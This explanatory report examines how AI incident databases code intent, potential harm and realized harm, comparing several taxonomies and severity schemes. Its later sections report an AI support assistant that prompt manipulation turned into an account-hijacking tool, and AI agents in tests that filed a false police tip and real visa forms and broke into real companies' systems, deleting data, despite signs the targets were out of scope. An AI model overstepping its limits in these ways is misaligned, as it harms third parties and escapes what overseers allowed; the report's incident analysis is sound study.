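# Separating intent, capability and harm in AI incident records

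## What an AI incident record contains and the three questions it must answer

An AI incident record is a database entry describing an event in which an AI system played a part in harm to people, property or the environment. Some databases also record events that nearly caused harm. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators have filed and studied accidents for decades. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, a paper by the AI Incident Database's editors, partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. People who collect AI incident records hope for a similar improvement in AI safety.

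A typical record has three layers: a source report, an edited summary and a set of coded fields. One example is Incident 1695, which was on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, in September 2026. Its source report is an article by the Australian broadcaster ABC with the headline "Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated". The editors wrote their own title, in which an AI medical scribe (software that listens to an appointment and writes the notes) "reportedly" added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to a patient's medical record. Their title describes what the software did, whereas the headline is about how the patient felt, and the word "reportedly" indicates how certain the claim is.

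The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) treats reports as evidence and the summary as the database's own account of the event. One event can have many reports, so a lawsuit two years later adds a report to the existing record instead of opening a new one. Editors also fill in coded fields for the date, the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer (whoever put it to use, such as a hospital or a criminal), the systems involved, and the "harmed or nearly harmed" parties. Further codes come from taxonomies, fixed lists of categories such as types of harm or causes of failure. The database hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same event differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody has applied any of them to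 the whole collection.

Anyone who filters, counts or charts incidents works from the codes, so a distinction the codes lack is missing from every chart, even if the original article made it clearly. For example, an analyst can count the entries in the "harmed or nearly harmed" field but cannot tell from the count alone how many of those people were harmed.

### Four databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Volunteers and experts submit reports, most of them press articles, and human editors decide which to accept. A report must describe a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and harm or a credible near harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) counted more than 300 incidents and more than 2,000 reports in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, and by September 2026 the incident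 numbering had reached 1697. According to Atherton and McGregor, the editors do not rule on whether allegations are true, and they expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories to be overrepresented.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which relies mostly on software to choose its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news-tracking service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small language model discards groups that appear irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and if those labels differ from the event's first label, the event takes the label that most of its articles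 received. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard when two of its three articles are labelled hazards. The majority label among press articles can therefore determine whether the record counts harm as having happened.

In early November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards, counted together. The OECD does not verify the underlying articles, and it thinks the collection is probably only a subset of what happens worldwide.

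The AIAAIC Repository is the oldest of the four. A notice on the research blog beSpacific, *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, names Charlie Pownall as the repository's founder and says its spreadsheet has more than 1,000 entries. Pownall began it in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and it is now an open resource, independent of government and industry. Anyone can submit a case through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it against the repository's criteria. AIAAIC particularly wants cases of demonstrable harm, but it also wants cases in which secrecy about a system fed a controversy or backlash, so an outcry can be grounds for recording an event.

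The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, uses a language model to code them, and its *AI Incident Tracker* covered 1,600 incidents this way. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the model codes each incident under five taxonomies. One is a severity scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), which the model applies separately to ten types of harm. The group warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that readers should treat trends as indicative. Because the tracker relies on the AIID's reports, it also uses the AIID's criteria for which events count, which include near harms.

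### Where the definitions part

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's vocabulary. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

- injury or harm to people's health, which includes psychological harm;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
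- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A serious AI incident involves a more severe form of at least one of the same four harms: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident, or to a disaster that overwhelms a community's capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as "serious".

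The OECD terms therefore differ in whether harm happened and how serious it was or might have been. The AIID uses a different boundary. Atherton and McGregor define an AI incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and an AI issue as an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

McGregor and colleagues proposed the second category in 2022 because a growing number of reports fitted no existing category. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors kept these off the incident list until someone could point to a known misidentification. The new category follows the practice in computer security, where a known software weakness and an actual exposure of someone's data are separate entries, and people can fix the weakness without waiting for an exposure.

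The two vocabularies classify harm that happened in the same way but differ on near misses, which are events that came close to causing harm but did not. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, while the AIID counts them as incidents if something outside the AI system stopped the harm.

| What took place | OECD term | AIID term |
|---|---|---|
| Harm followed | Incident, or serious incident | Incident |
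| A specific event came close to harm, and an outsider stopped it | Hazard, or serious hazard | Incident |
| Someone found a weakness, but no harmful event has followed | Hazard, or serious hazard | Issue |

AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm". Like the AIID's definition, it leaves open whether harm occurred, whereas in the OECD's scheme "incident" implies that it did. Aviation, the supposed model, uses "incident" for the milder event. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an "incident", but if it burns a crew member it becomes an "accident".

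Records can contain errors even when the definitions are clear. In October 2026 AIM listed a biotech company's experiment in which an AI agent chose a gene therapy and guided a robotic injector into a live mouse's brain. According to the summary, no harm was reported. AIM still labelled the event an "incident", with a machine-written explanation that the AI was used where harm could have occurred, which is the OECD's test for a hazard. Another record from the same week concerns a service that installed AI coding tools at twelve organisations with the security protections switched off. Its summary includes the phrase "realized harm to affected companies", but AIM classed the event as a hazard, with the explanation that no harm has yet occurred. Two records are too few to estimate an error rate, but both errors concern the distinction between what could have happened and what did.

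### The three questions

A record has to answer three separate questions. What was a person or system aiming at? What could have happened? What did happen?

For a person, the answer to the first question is intent. For an AI system, it is the apparent aim, the goal that the system's behaviour is consistent with, whether or not the system has anything like a mind. The answer to the second question is potential harm, the worst outcome that could credibly have followed. The answer to the third is realized harm, the harm that actually followed.

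The answer to one of the three questions is not a reliable guide to the others. The medical scribe caused distress, but the report contains no sign that anyone wanted to hurt the patient, so harm is poor evidence of a harmful aim. A fraud that fails at the last step has a harmful aim but may have no victim. AIM's hazard list includes the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a model that can find and exploit software flaws and to which Google restricts access. The potential harm is large, but the record contains no attack or attacker.

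The potential harm of an incident is at least as great as the harm that occurred, because whatever happened could have happened, and it may be greater. A false note about drug use that distressed a patient might also have led a later doctor to withhold a treatment, and a coder can't judge from the distress how likely that was.

Perset and Aranda come close to separating these matters. Their survey of more than 30 frameworks lists the "materialisation" of harm, potential or actual, as a dimension separate from severity. But one of the severity scales they collected, which runs from hazard through incident and serious incident to accident and catastrophe, mixes the two. Its first level records whether harm happened and the later levels record how much, so a hazard that could have killed thousands ranks below an incident that cost someone a small sum. Intent is not among their dimensions of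 harm. That is reasonable in a list about harm, but a record built only from the list could not distinguish a fraud from a malfunction.

### One scam, coded twice

Atherton and McGregor give the example of a scammer who uses a cloned voice to deceive someone. The victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. The guide classes this as near harm, provided the sources document both the chain of events and the intervention. The example doesn't include an amount, so suppose the transfer was for $20,000, most of the victim's savings.

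Suppose the database has a single field called "severity", with levels from 1 to 5 like those of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. One coder rates what happened and enters 1, since the money never left the account. A second rates what nearly happened and enters 4. A third thinks both numbers are wrong and enters 3. All three have read the article correctly, but they disagree because the field doesn't specify which question the rating should answer.

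A written rule would make the coders agree, but the field would still leave out the same information. The table compares the scam with two invented incidents. In the first, the same scam succeeds. In the second, a company's AI payment software misreads an invoice and queues a $20,000 payment to the wrong account, and an employee catches the error. The severity numbers are illustrative.

| Event | Severity, if coders rate the result | Severity, if coders rate the potential | Aim | Potential harm | Realized harm |
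|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scam; bank employee stops the transfer | 1 | 4 | Theft by deception | Loss of $20,000 | No money lost |
| The same scam; the transfer goes through | 4 | 4 | Theft by deception | Loss of $20,000 | $20,000 lost |
| Payment software misreads an invoice; employee stops the transfer | 1 | 4 | Paying a supplier | Loss of $20,000 | No money lost |

If coders rate the actual harm, the stopped scam and the software error get the same code, and a search for serious cases misses both. If they rate the potential harm, all three events get the same code, and a statistician who totals the losses from events coded 4 will include money that nobody lost. Recording intent, capability and harm in separate fields distinguishes all three events.

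The last column also needs more detail than "none". A person who has just heard a relative's voice begging for money may be badly shaken, and the OECD counts psychological harm as harm to health. The stopped scam is a hazard in the OECD's terms if we consider only the money, but an incident if the victim suffered psychological harm. The coder should therefore record that no money was lost and, if the article doesn't describe the victim's state, that any psychological harm is unknown. The coder should also record the bank employee as the barrier, meaning the safeguard, person or circumstance that stopped the event from going further, because a severity number doesn't include this.

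A single number is useful for sorting and displaying a long list of incidents, but it is better to store the three answers separately. Three fields take longer to fill in and leave more blanks, but they preserve details such as the theft, the $20,000 and the bank employee, which nobody could recover from a score of 3. Anyone who has the three answers can also compute a ranking from them under whatever rule suits the purpose, and can change the rule later.

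### Who needs which field

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses of incident information, including fixing systems so that a past harm does not recur, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. The absence of a loss would matter little to an engineer at the bank. The engineer would want to know the potential harm and the barrier that prevented it, because the stopped scam is evidence that staff training worked and that something earlier in the chain failed.

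A statistician who estimates losses needs realized harm separated from everything else, and can be misled by labels applied before the data reaches them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, combines AIID records, company reports of blocked misuse and lawsuits into one incident index, and acknowledges that the index does not separate near misses from actual harms. It lists the AIID's records under "harms realized", although the AIID's definition of an incident includes near harms.

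Policymakers want records that cover a wide range of details, so that governments can identify high-risk systems and compare cases across borders. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started from 88 candidate criteria for this purpose and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. A regulator who enforces a reporting duty needs a narrower set of facts, those that decide whether the law applies, and these vary between laws. The EU's AI Act ties its "serious incident" to harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 also covers some deceptive behaviour by a model before any harm.

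## Recording what a person aimed at

Several schemes for coding AI incidents have a field for intent, but they define it differently. "Intentional" can mean that an AI system behaved predictably, that somebody pursued a goal and got the outcome they expected, or that somebody wanted to do harm. A voice-cloning scam meets all three definitions, since the scammer expects the clone to work and wants the victim's money. If a company knows its new software will make some employees' lives harder, but would prefer that it didn't, the case meets only the first two.

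### Predictable, expected or wanted

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, wrote one of the early taxonomies for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes a field called "Probable level of intent", which has three codes. Two annotators classified each incident independently, with these results:

- "Accident" (72 incidents): the evidence shows, or makes it very likely, that unexpected behaviour by the system caused the harm.
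- "Unclear" (24 incidents): the evidence is contradictory or too thin to choose.
- "Deliberate or expected" (4 incidents): the evidence shows, or makes it very likely, that the system did roughly what somebody responsible for it expected.

None of these definitions mentions a wish to harm anyone. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes how Starbucks used an algorithm to schedule employees' shifts according to predicted store traffic. The schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks deployed the software to cause hardship. But the software apparently worked as Starbucks expected, so a coder who follows the CSETv0 definition should enter "deliberate or expected".

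The opposite mismatch would occur if an army's autonomous weapon malfunctioned and killed the wrong people. The correct code would be "accident" because the harm arose from unexpected behaviour, although the army meant the weapon to kill. The figure of 4 in 100 is therefore closer to an estimate of how often harmful systems behaved as expected, and the 24 unclear incidents make even that estimate uncertain. It does not estimate how often people use AI maliciously.

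*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different scheme, the MIT causal taxonomy, which sorts risks rather than incidents. Its database holds 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications, each coded on three variables. "Entity" is the main cause (a human, an AI system or something else). "Timing" is whether the risk arises before or after deployment. "Intent" is whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, with "other" for sources that don't specify. The coders classified each risk as its source presented it, without adding their own interpretation. They coded 34% of the risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 31% as other.

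Simon Mylius later applied the taxonomy automatically to incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 coded "other". The "other" share was 31% for risks but about 1% for incidents. News articles usually contain more detail about an event than a list of risks contains about a general danger, which may explain part of the difference. But CSET's annotators, who worked from incidents in the same database, left 24 of 100 unclear. This comparison is a good reason to check a sample of the automated coder's answers by hand, though it doesn't prove that the coder guessed, because the samples and definitions differ.

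A second problem is that the codes don't show whose goal made an incident intentional. Of the same 988 incidents, 699 have an AI system as the main "entity" behind them, 281 have a human and 8 have something else. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must therefore be coded "AI", because the other two groups contain only 289 incidents. The definition's example is an AI system that somebody intentionally programmed to deceive, where the goal belongs to the programmer. In other incidents the coder may have meant the apparent aim of the system, which needs a separate field.

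### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann, who also works at CSET, starts from how the harm came about. She divides six mechanisms of harm into intentional and unintentional groups, and the intentional ones differ in who wants to do harm.

| Mechanism | Who intends harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | The user, against the developer's intentions | Forum users made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with software from ElevenLabs |
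| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | Users wrote prompts that got round ChatGPT's safeguards |
| AI failure | Nobody | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of a programme's beneficiaries |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid |
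| Integration harm | Nobody | Starbucks's scheduling algorithm |

Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended, but putting it into a particular setting has harmful side effects. The Starbucks case fits this category more naturally than "deliberate or expected".

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from a study of more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Nobody had selected those incidents at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so she tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200. She found AI failures in 89 of them. In another 48, she could not determine whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one for a harmful purpose, because outsiders rarely know which model a system contains. (An incident can have several mechanisms, so the counts for the six do not add up to 200.)

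Both possibilities for those 48 incidents are intentional, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the total for intentional harm. But it means that for almost a quarter of the sample, we can't tell from the available evidence whether the developer or the user was responsible. A regulator who wants to ban harmful products needs to know about developers, while a platform that wants to suspend accounts needs to know about users.

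Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum. Some developers and deployers neglect to consider the consequences, and others recklessly disregard harm they could easily have foreseen. She places both groups between unforeseeable side effects and obvious malice. Such cases blur the line between harm by design and integration harm. To classify them, a coder would need to know how a company made its decisions, and that information is generally not public. Hoffmann assumes the harm in these cases was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

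This default is defensible for a single record because it avoids accusing a company of malice without evidence. It is riskier in a total because it shifts every uncertain case in the same direction. The table uses published counts from the other two schemes to show how large the effect can be. It gives the share of records that would count as intentional under three rules for the unclear ones. In the CSETv0 figures, "intentional" means "deliberate or expected".

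| Data | Treat unclear as unintentional | Leave unclear out | Treat unclear as intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0, 100 incidents | 4% | 5% | 28% |
| MIT causal taxonomy, 988 incidents | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| MIT causal taxonomy, 1,612 risks | 34% | 49% | 65% |

In CSETv0, the choice of default changes the intentional share by a factor of seven. In the automated codes, it barely changes the share, but only because the automated coder almost never assigned "other".

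The test is less exact for Hoffmann's own sample because she doesn't report how many edge cases she found. The default applies only to the choice between harm by design and integration harm, so it doesn't affect the 89 AI failures. But 89 is 12 short of a majority of the 200 incidents. Her conclusion that most incidents arise from unintentional mechanisms therefore also depends on oversight failures and integration harms, and the default increases the count of integration harms. If 20 of the 200 incidents were edge cases, reversing the default could raise the intentional share by up to 10 percentage points. Publishing "unclear" as a separate count would let readers make this calculation.

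### Degrees of fault

A binary field has no good place for a company that ignored a warning. Criminal law has a finer scale, and the best-known American version is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. It distinguishes four states of mind. Applied to a harmful result, they are:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow.
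- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk but isn't.

The *Second Draft of Report No. 2*, part of a proposed criminal code for Washington, D.C., illustrates the difference between purpose and knowledge with the example of a children's rights advocate who blows up a factory that uses child labour. The advocate would prefer not to hurt the night guard but is practically certain that the explosion will kill him, and therefore kills him knowingly but not purposely.

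The scale applies separately to what a person does and to what results from it. Someone may post a fake video on purpose but be reckless about whether it ruins the subject's career. A coder who enters "intentional" could mean either the posting or the damage to the career, so the record should specify which.

The table below shows how the scale relates to the fields above. In every row, a hypothetical landlord screens tenants with the same AI tool, which rejects nearly all applicants from one ethnic group. The CSETv0 column follows from a plain reading of its definition.

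| Landlord's state of mind | Legal level | CSETv0 code | Did the landlord want the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the tool in order to exclude the group | Purpose | Deliberate or expected | Yes |
| Wanted reliable tenants, but was practically certain that the tool would exclude the group | Knowledge | Deliberate or expected | No |
| Read a test report that warned of a serious risk, and ignored it | Recklessness | Probably accident | No |
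| Never looked into the risk, although any careful landlord would have | Negligence | Accident | No |
| Tested the tool carefully and found nothing | No fault | Accident | No |

CSETv0 separates knowledge from recklessness, whereas a field for the wish to harm separates purpose from knowledge. Both put the landlord who ignored the report in the same category as the one who tested carefully. This is a serious loss for anyone trying to prevent the next incident, because the first case called for a penalty or a rule and the second for a better test.

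The legal scale is still a poor choice for a compulsory field, because a coder with three press articles usually lacks the evidence a court hears before assigning a level. Assigning a level to a company is even harder, since one employee may have read the test report while another signed the contract. It would be better to record the underlying facts, such as "the supplier sent the landlord a test report in March", and to add a legal level only when a court has found one.

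### Whose aim?

An incident can also involve several people with conflicting aims. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes how hackers took over Instagram accounts in April 2026 by manipulating Meta's AI support assistant. Meta had built and deployed the assistant to automate customer service and account recovery. The hackers used simple text prompts to make it link other people's accounts to new email addresses. Some accounts then displayed pro-Iranian messages, and others appeared for sale on messaging platforms. The victims included ordinary users, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House account.

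Meta, which developed and deployed the assistant, wanted cheaper and faster support. A typical user wanted help with an account, and the hackers wanted to steal accounts. A single intent field can record only one of these aims, and its definition determines which. The assistant behaved unexpectedly from Meta's perspective but as the hackers expected, so its code under CSETv0 depends on whether the hackers count as "responsible" for a system they manipulated but did not own.

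Specifying "the deployer's intent" doesn't help either, because databases differ on who the deployer was. Atherton and McGregor include attackers among the possible deployers, and the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers in that role. Allmendinger and colleagues use the EU AI Act's definitions and name only Meta. A researcher coding the deployer's aim would find only customer service in their dataset, but both customer service and theft in the AI Incident Database. The safest solution is to record each party's aim next to its name and role.

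### How computer security records motives

Computer security already has a scheme that attaches aims to the people involved. It is called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) explains its four main parts:

- the actor, who caused or contributed to the incident and may be external, internal or a business partner;
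- the action, which belongs to one of seven categories: malware, hacking, social (deceiving or pressuring people), misuse, physical, error and environmental;
- the asset, such as a server, a laptop or a person;
- the attribute, meaning whether the asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, collects incident data from almost a hundred contributors each year and uses VERIS to put it into a common form. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) says that details of an incident are often missing, partly because victims are secretive.

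VERIS records motive under the actor, so an outsider and an employee involved in the same incident can have different motives. *Actor Variables* lists espionage, fear, financial gain, fun, grudge, ideology, convenience and "secondary", which means helping with a different attack. It also includes "other", "unknown" and, for unintentional actions, "NA". Coders can select several motives for each actor.

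For the Instagram incident, a coder could enter the hackers as external actors, with hacking as the action and ideology and financial gain as possible motives. If a programming mistake at Meta turned out to have left the assistant open to manipulation, the coder could add an internal actor with the action "error" and the motive "NA". The record would then keep the malicious act and the honest mistake separate.

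The separate values for "NA" and "unknown" also avoid the problem with Hoffmann's default. Coders use "NA" when they find that somebody acted unintentionally and "unknown" when they don't have the evidence to tell. Anyone who later counts the intentional incidents can then decide how to treat the unknown cases.

VERIS records the status of an event in another field, as "confirmed", "suspected", "near miss" or "false positive". The *Incident Tracking Task*, a California government guide that draws on VERIS, treats near misses as unsuccessful attacks. The coder can fill in the actor, action and asset for a near miss but leaves the attribute blank, because an entry there would imply that the attack had damaged something. Analysts can then study the attempt and still exclude it from their incident totals.

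This would work well for the voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped. The record would still include the scammer's financial motive and the deception, and the blank attribute would show that the theft failed. But local adaptations can lose this feature. The Queensland Government's version lists only confirmed incidents, suspected incidents and false positives, so it has no separate status for a real attack that failed.

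### Intended purpose and misuse

A system's intended purpose is what its developer or deployer meant it to do. This is usually easier to establish than a motive, because companies describe their products in advertisements, manuals and contracts. Schemes disagree about whether "misuse" must be malicious or can be any departure from that purpose, and about who can commit it.

Hoffmann counts only malicious use that goes against the developer's intentions, and leaves out cases such as students getting AI to do their homework. Atherton and McGregor describe misuse as intentionally using AI to cause or facilitate harm, even when the tool functions as designed. In VERIS, misuse is any use of an organisation's resources or privileges contrary to what the organisation intended, whether or not it is malicious. Only people whom the organisation trusts, such as employees, can commit it. The three definitions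 give different answers for some common events:

| Event | Hoffmann | Atherton and McGregor | Queensland Government, following VERIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager uses a "nudify" app to humiliate a classmate | Harm by design | Misuse | Not misuse |
| A criminal outside the company uses a general chatbot to write malicious software, then attacks the company with it | Misuse | Misuse | Malware |
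| An employee pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot to save time | Not misuse | Not misuse | Misuse |

Each definition suits its purpose, since an employer has good reason to worry about careless employees and a model developer about criminals. But adding up "misuse" across databases would combine events that have little in common. Two simpler fields would avoid this by recording whether the use departed from the system's intended purpose and whether the user meant to cause harm. In that order, the answers would be "no" and "yes" for the nudify app, "yes" and "yes" for the criminal, and "yes" and "no" for the employee.

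### What an "undetermined" code can hide

People who compile death statistics also have to code events whose intent nobody has established. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for accidental poisoning, intentional self-poisoning and poisoning of undetermined intent. The last is for deaths in which the authorities do not have enough information to tell an accident from self-harm or assault.

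An "undetermined" code can make the counts of both suicides and accidents too low. Suppose medical examiners in one region rule 40 poisoning deaths suicides and 30 accidents, and leave another 30 undetermined. If 10 of the undetermined deaths were suicides and 20 were accidents, the true totals are 50 each, so the official figures are 20% too low for suicides and 40% too low for accidents. Counting every undetermined death as an accident would give 60 accidents, and counting every one as a suicide would give 70 suicides, so neither default would correct the figures.

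A statistician could estimate the true split by finding which circumstances distinguish the known suicides from the known accidents, then looking for those circumstances in the undetermined deaths. But this method relies on the examiners' own rulings, so if examiners tend to call a death a suicide only when there is a history of suicidal behaviour, the estimate will have the same bias.

Researchers could do something similar with AI incidents by taking a random sample of the records coded "unclear", searching for later court filings or company disclosures, and estimating how the rest would divide. They would have less evidence than a statistician who studies deaths, because no medical examiner investigates each AI incident and press coverage often stops before anybody establishes a motive. But even a rough estimate would be better than an untested default. The method requires a separate code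 for unclear cases so that researchers can find them later.

### Who may state a motive

A claim about motive can come from the person who acted, a court, an investigator, a victim, a journalist or the coder, and some of these sources are more reliable than others. A confession to fraud is strong evidence, but a company's denial that it knew about a defect is weaker because the company has an obvious interest in denying it. Atherton and McGregor write that official documents can be authoritative about what an institution did and still protect it from blame.

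Under the guide, editors match a record's wording to its evidence. If a regulator or court has formally found a violation, they may state the finding directly. If the only source is a lawsuit, they write "allegedly", and they keep that word after a settlement in which the defendant admits nothing. Claims that a government is behind an influence campaign must follow the source's wording. An account's origin, language or political themes are not enough to establish state control.

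The guide also advises editors to leave speculation about motives, and usually their own interpretation of intent, out of an incident's description. This fits the editors' policy of not ruling on whether allegations are true. In a description of about 500 characters, readers would have trouble telling an editor's guess about motive from the well-documented facts beside it.

The rule protects people from unsupported accusations, but when a description contains no motive, readers can't tell whether the sources gave none or the editor left it out as a precaution. The automated MIT codes assign an intent to 976 of 988 incidents in the same database, so a user who filters by "intentional" gets the kind of judgement that the editors avoided. A coded field would be a better place for motives than the description, provided that it includes the source of the claim and a measure of confidence.

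Existing schemes handle confidence in two ways. CSETv0's definitions set a threshold, so a coder should choose "accident" or "deliberate or expected" only if that label is at least highly likely to be right. The VERIS fields in the *Incident Tracking Task* include a separate rating of how certain the coder is that the information is accurate. That rating preserves more detail than a threshold, but it applies to the whole incident. In the Instagram case, one rating would have to cover both Meta's well-documented plans for its assistant and the much less certain motives of anonymous hackers.

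It is more useful to rate each claim about an aim separately. For the Instagram incident, the entries might look like this (the confidence levels are illustrative):

| Party | Aim | Basis for the claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, as developer and deployer | Automate customer service and account recovery | Meta's own description of the product | High |
| Hackers | Take control of other people's accounts | They had the assistant link the accounts to new email addresses | High |
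| Hackers who offered accounts for sale | Financial gain | Inference from the offers | Medium |
| Hackers who posted pro-Iranian messages | Ideology | Inference from the messages | Low |

The last row has a low rating because a thief could post political messages as a joke or to mislead investigators. It also contains no claim that Iran's government was involved, because the messages alone could not support one. If a court later convicts one of the hackers and establishes a motive, an editor can revise that row without changing the rest of the record.

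## Recording what an AI system was trying to do

In the Instagram incident, the hackers had the harmful aim and Meta's assistant carried it out. Several incidents in 2026 involved no such outsider. AI agents, which are models that take long series of actions with little supervision, entered companies' computer systems and filed false information on a government website during tests. The people who set the tests wanted neither. A coder who reaches the intent field for one of these incidents could fill it with any of four things:

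| Possible meaning | Definition | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What people told the system to do and not to do | The prompt and the system's settings | Instructions have gaps |
| Apparent aim | The goal that the system's behaviour is consistent with | A log of its actions, and re-runs under changed conditions | Several goals can fit the same actions |
| Written reasoning | The explanation a model writes before it acts | The transcript | It can be incomplete or biased |
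| Operator's aim | What the people who ran the system wanted | Their plans, contracts and statements | They may want to protect their reputation |

An apparent aim is a hypothesis about behaviour. A thermostat behaves as if its goal were to keep a room at 20 degrees, and this description is useful because it helps us predict what will happen if someone opens a window. An apparent aim for an AI agent should likewise help us predict what the agent will do when conditions change.

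### False forms on government websites

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the simplest of the 2026 cases. Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved homicide and contained a police tip form. The model filled in the form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page didn't describe a perpetrator. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

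The model's instructions were to invent a sample task and do it. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, to open or sign in to an account, to give personal details and to make destructive submissions. But by the company's account the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so the limits didn't clearly cover this case. The model's apparent aim was to complete a plausible sample task. A person who submitted the same tip would almost certainly be lying to the police deliberately, but the model may have been producing the kind of text that usually goes in such a box. A coder can record that the statement was false without choosing between these explanations.

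A different model submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the US State Department's public website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. Nobody had processed any of them when reviewers found them, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the model filed them after practice environments failed to load. If so, the task was probably to fill in forms on a practice site, and the failure to load was a sign that something had gone wrong. The EconoTimes article does not describe the model's reasoning, so a coder who relies on it should enter "unknown" for whether the model recognized that the site was live.

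Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a category that fits both events, "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The company judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed earlier. Bot Mutiny notes that the company also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

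### Claude in other organisations' systems

The earlier intrusions came from "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret information called the flag. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found among 141,006 evaluation runs. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, and its September 9 assessment covers a fourth incident, from January.

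In all four, the prompt described a fictional scenario and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise. As is standard for such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

| Model | Reason to doubt that the target was part of the exercise | What it did | How it ended |
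|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Most of what it received from the network looked real | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then entered a security company's database | 15 outside systems installed the package; the repository removed it within an hour; the run timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It wrote that the target was a real website with real users | Entered the system of a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the most aggressive run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
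| An internal research model | It found genuine security certificates and, later, a real company's name | Entered another organisation's system after its assigned target shut down | It recognized the company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It wrote that some machines might be unrelated to the exercise | Entered an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |

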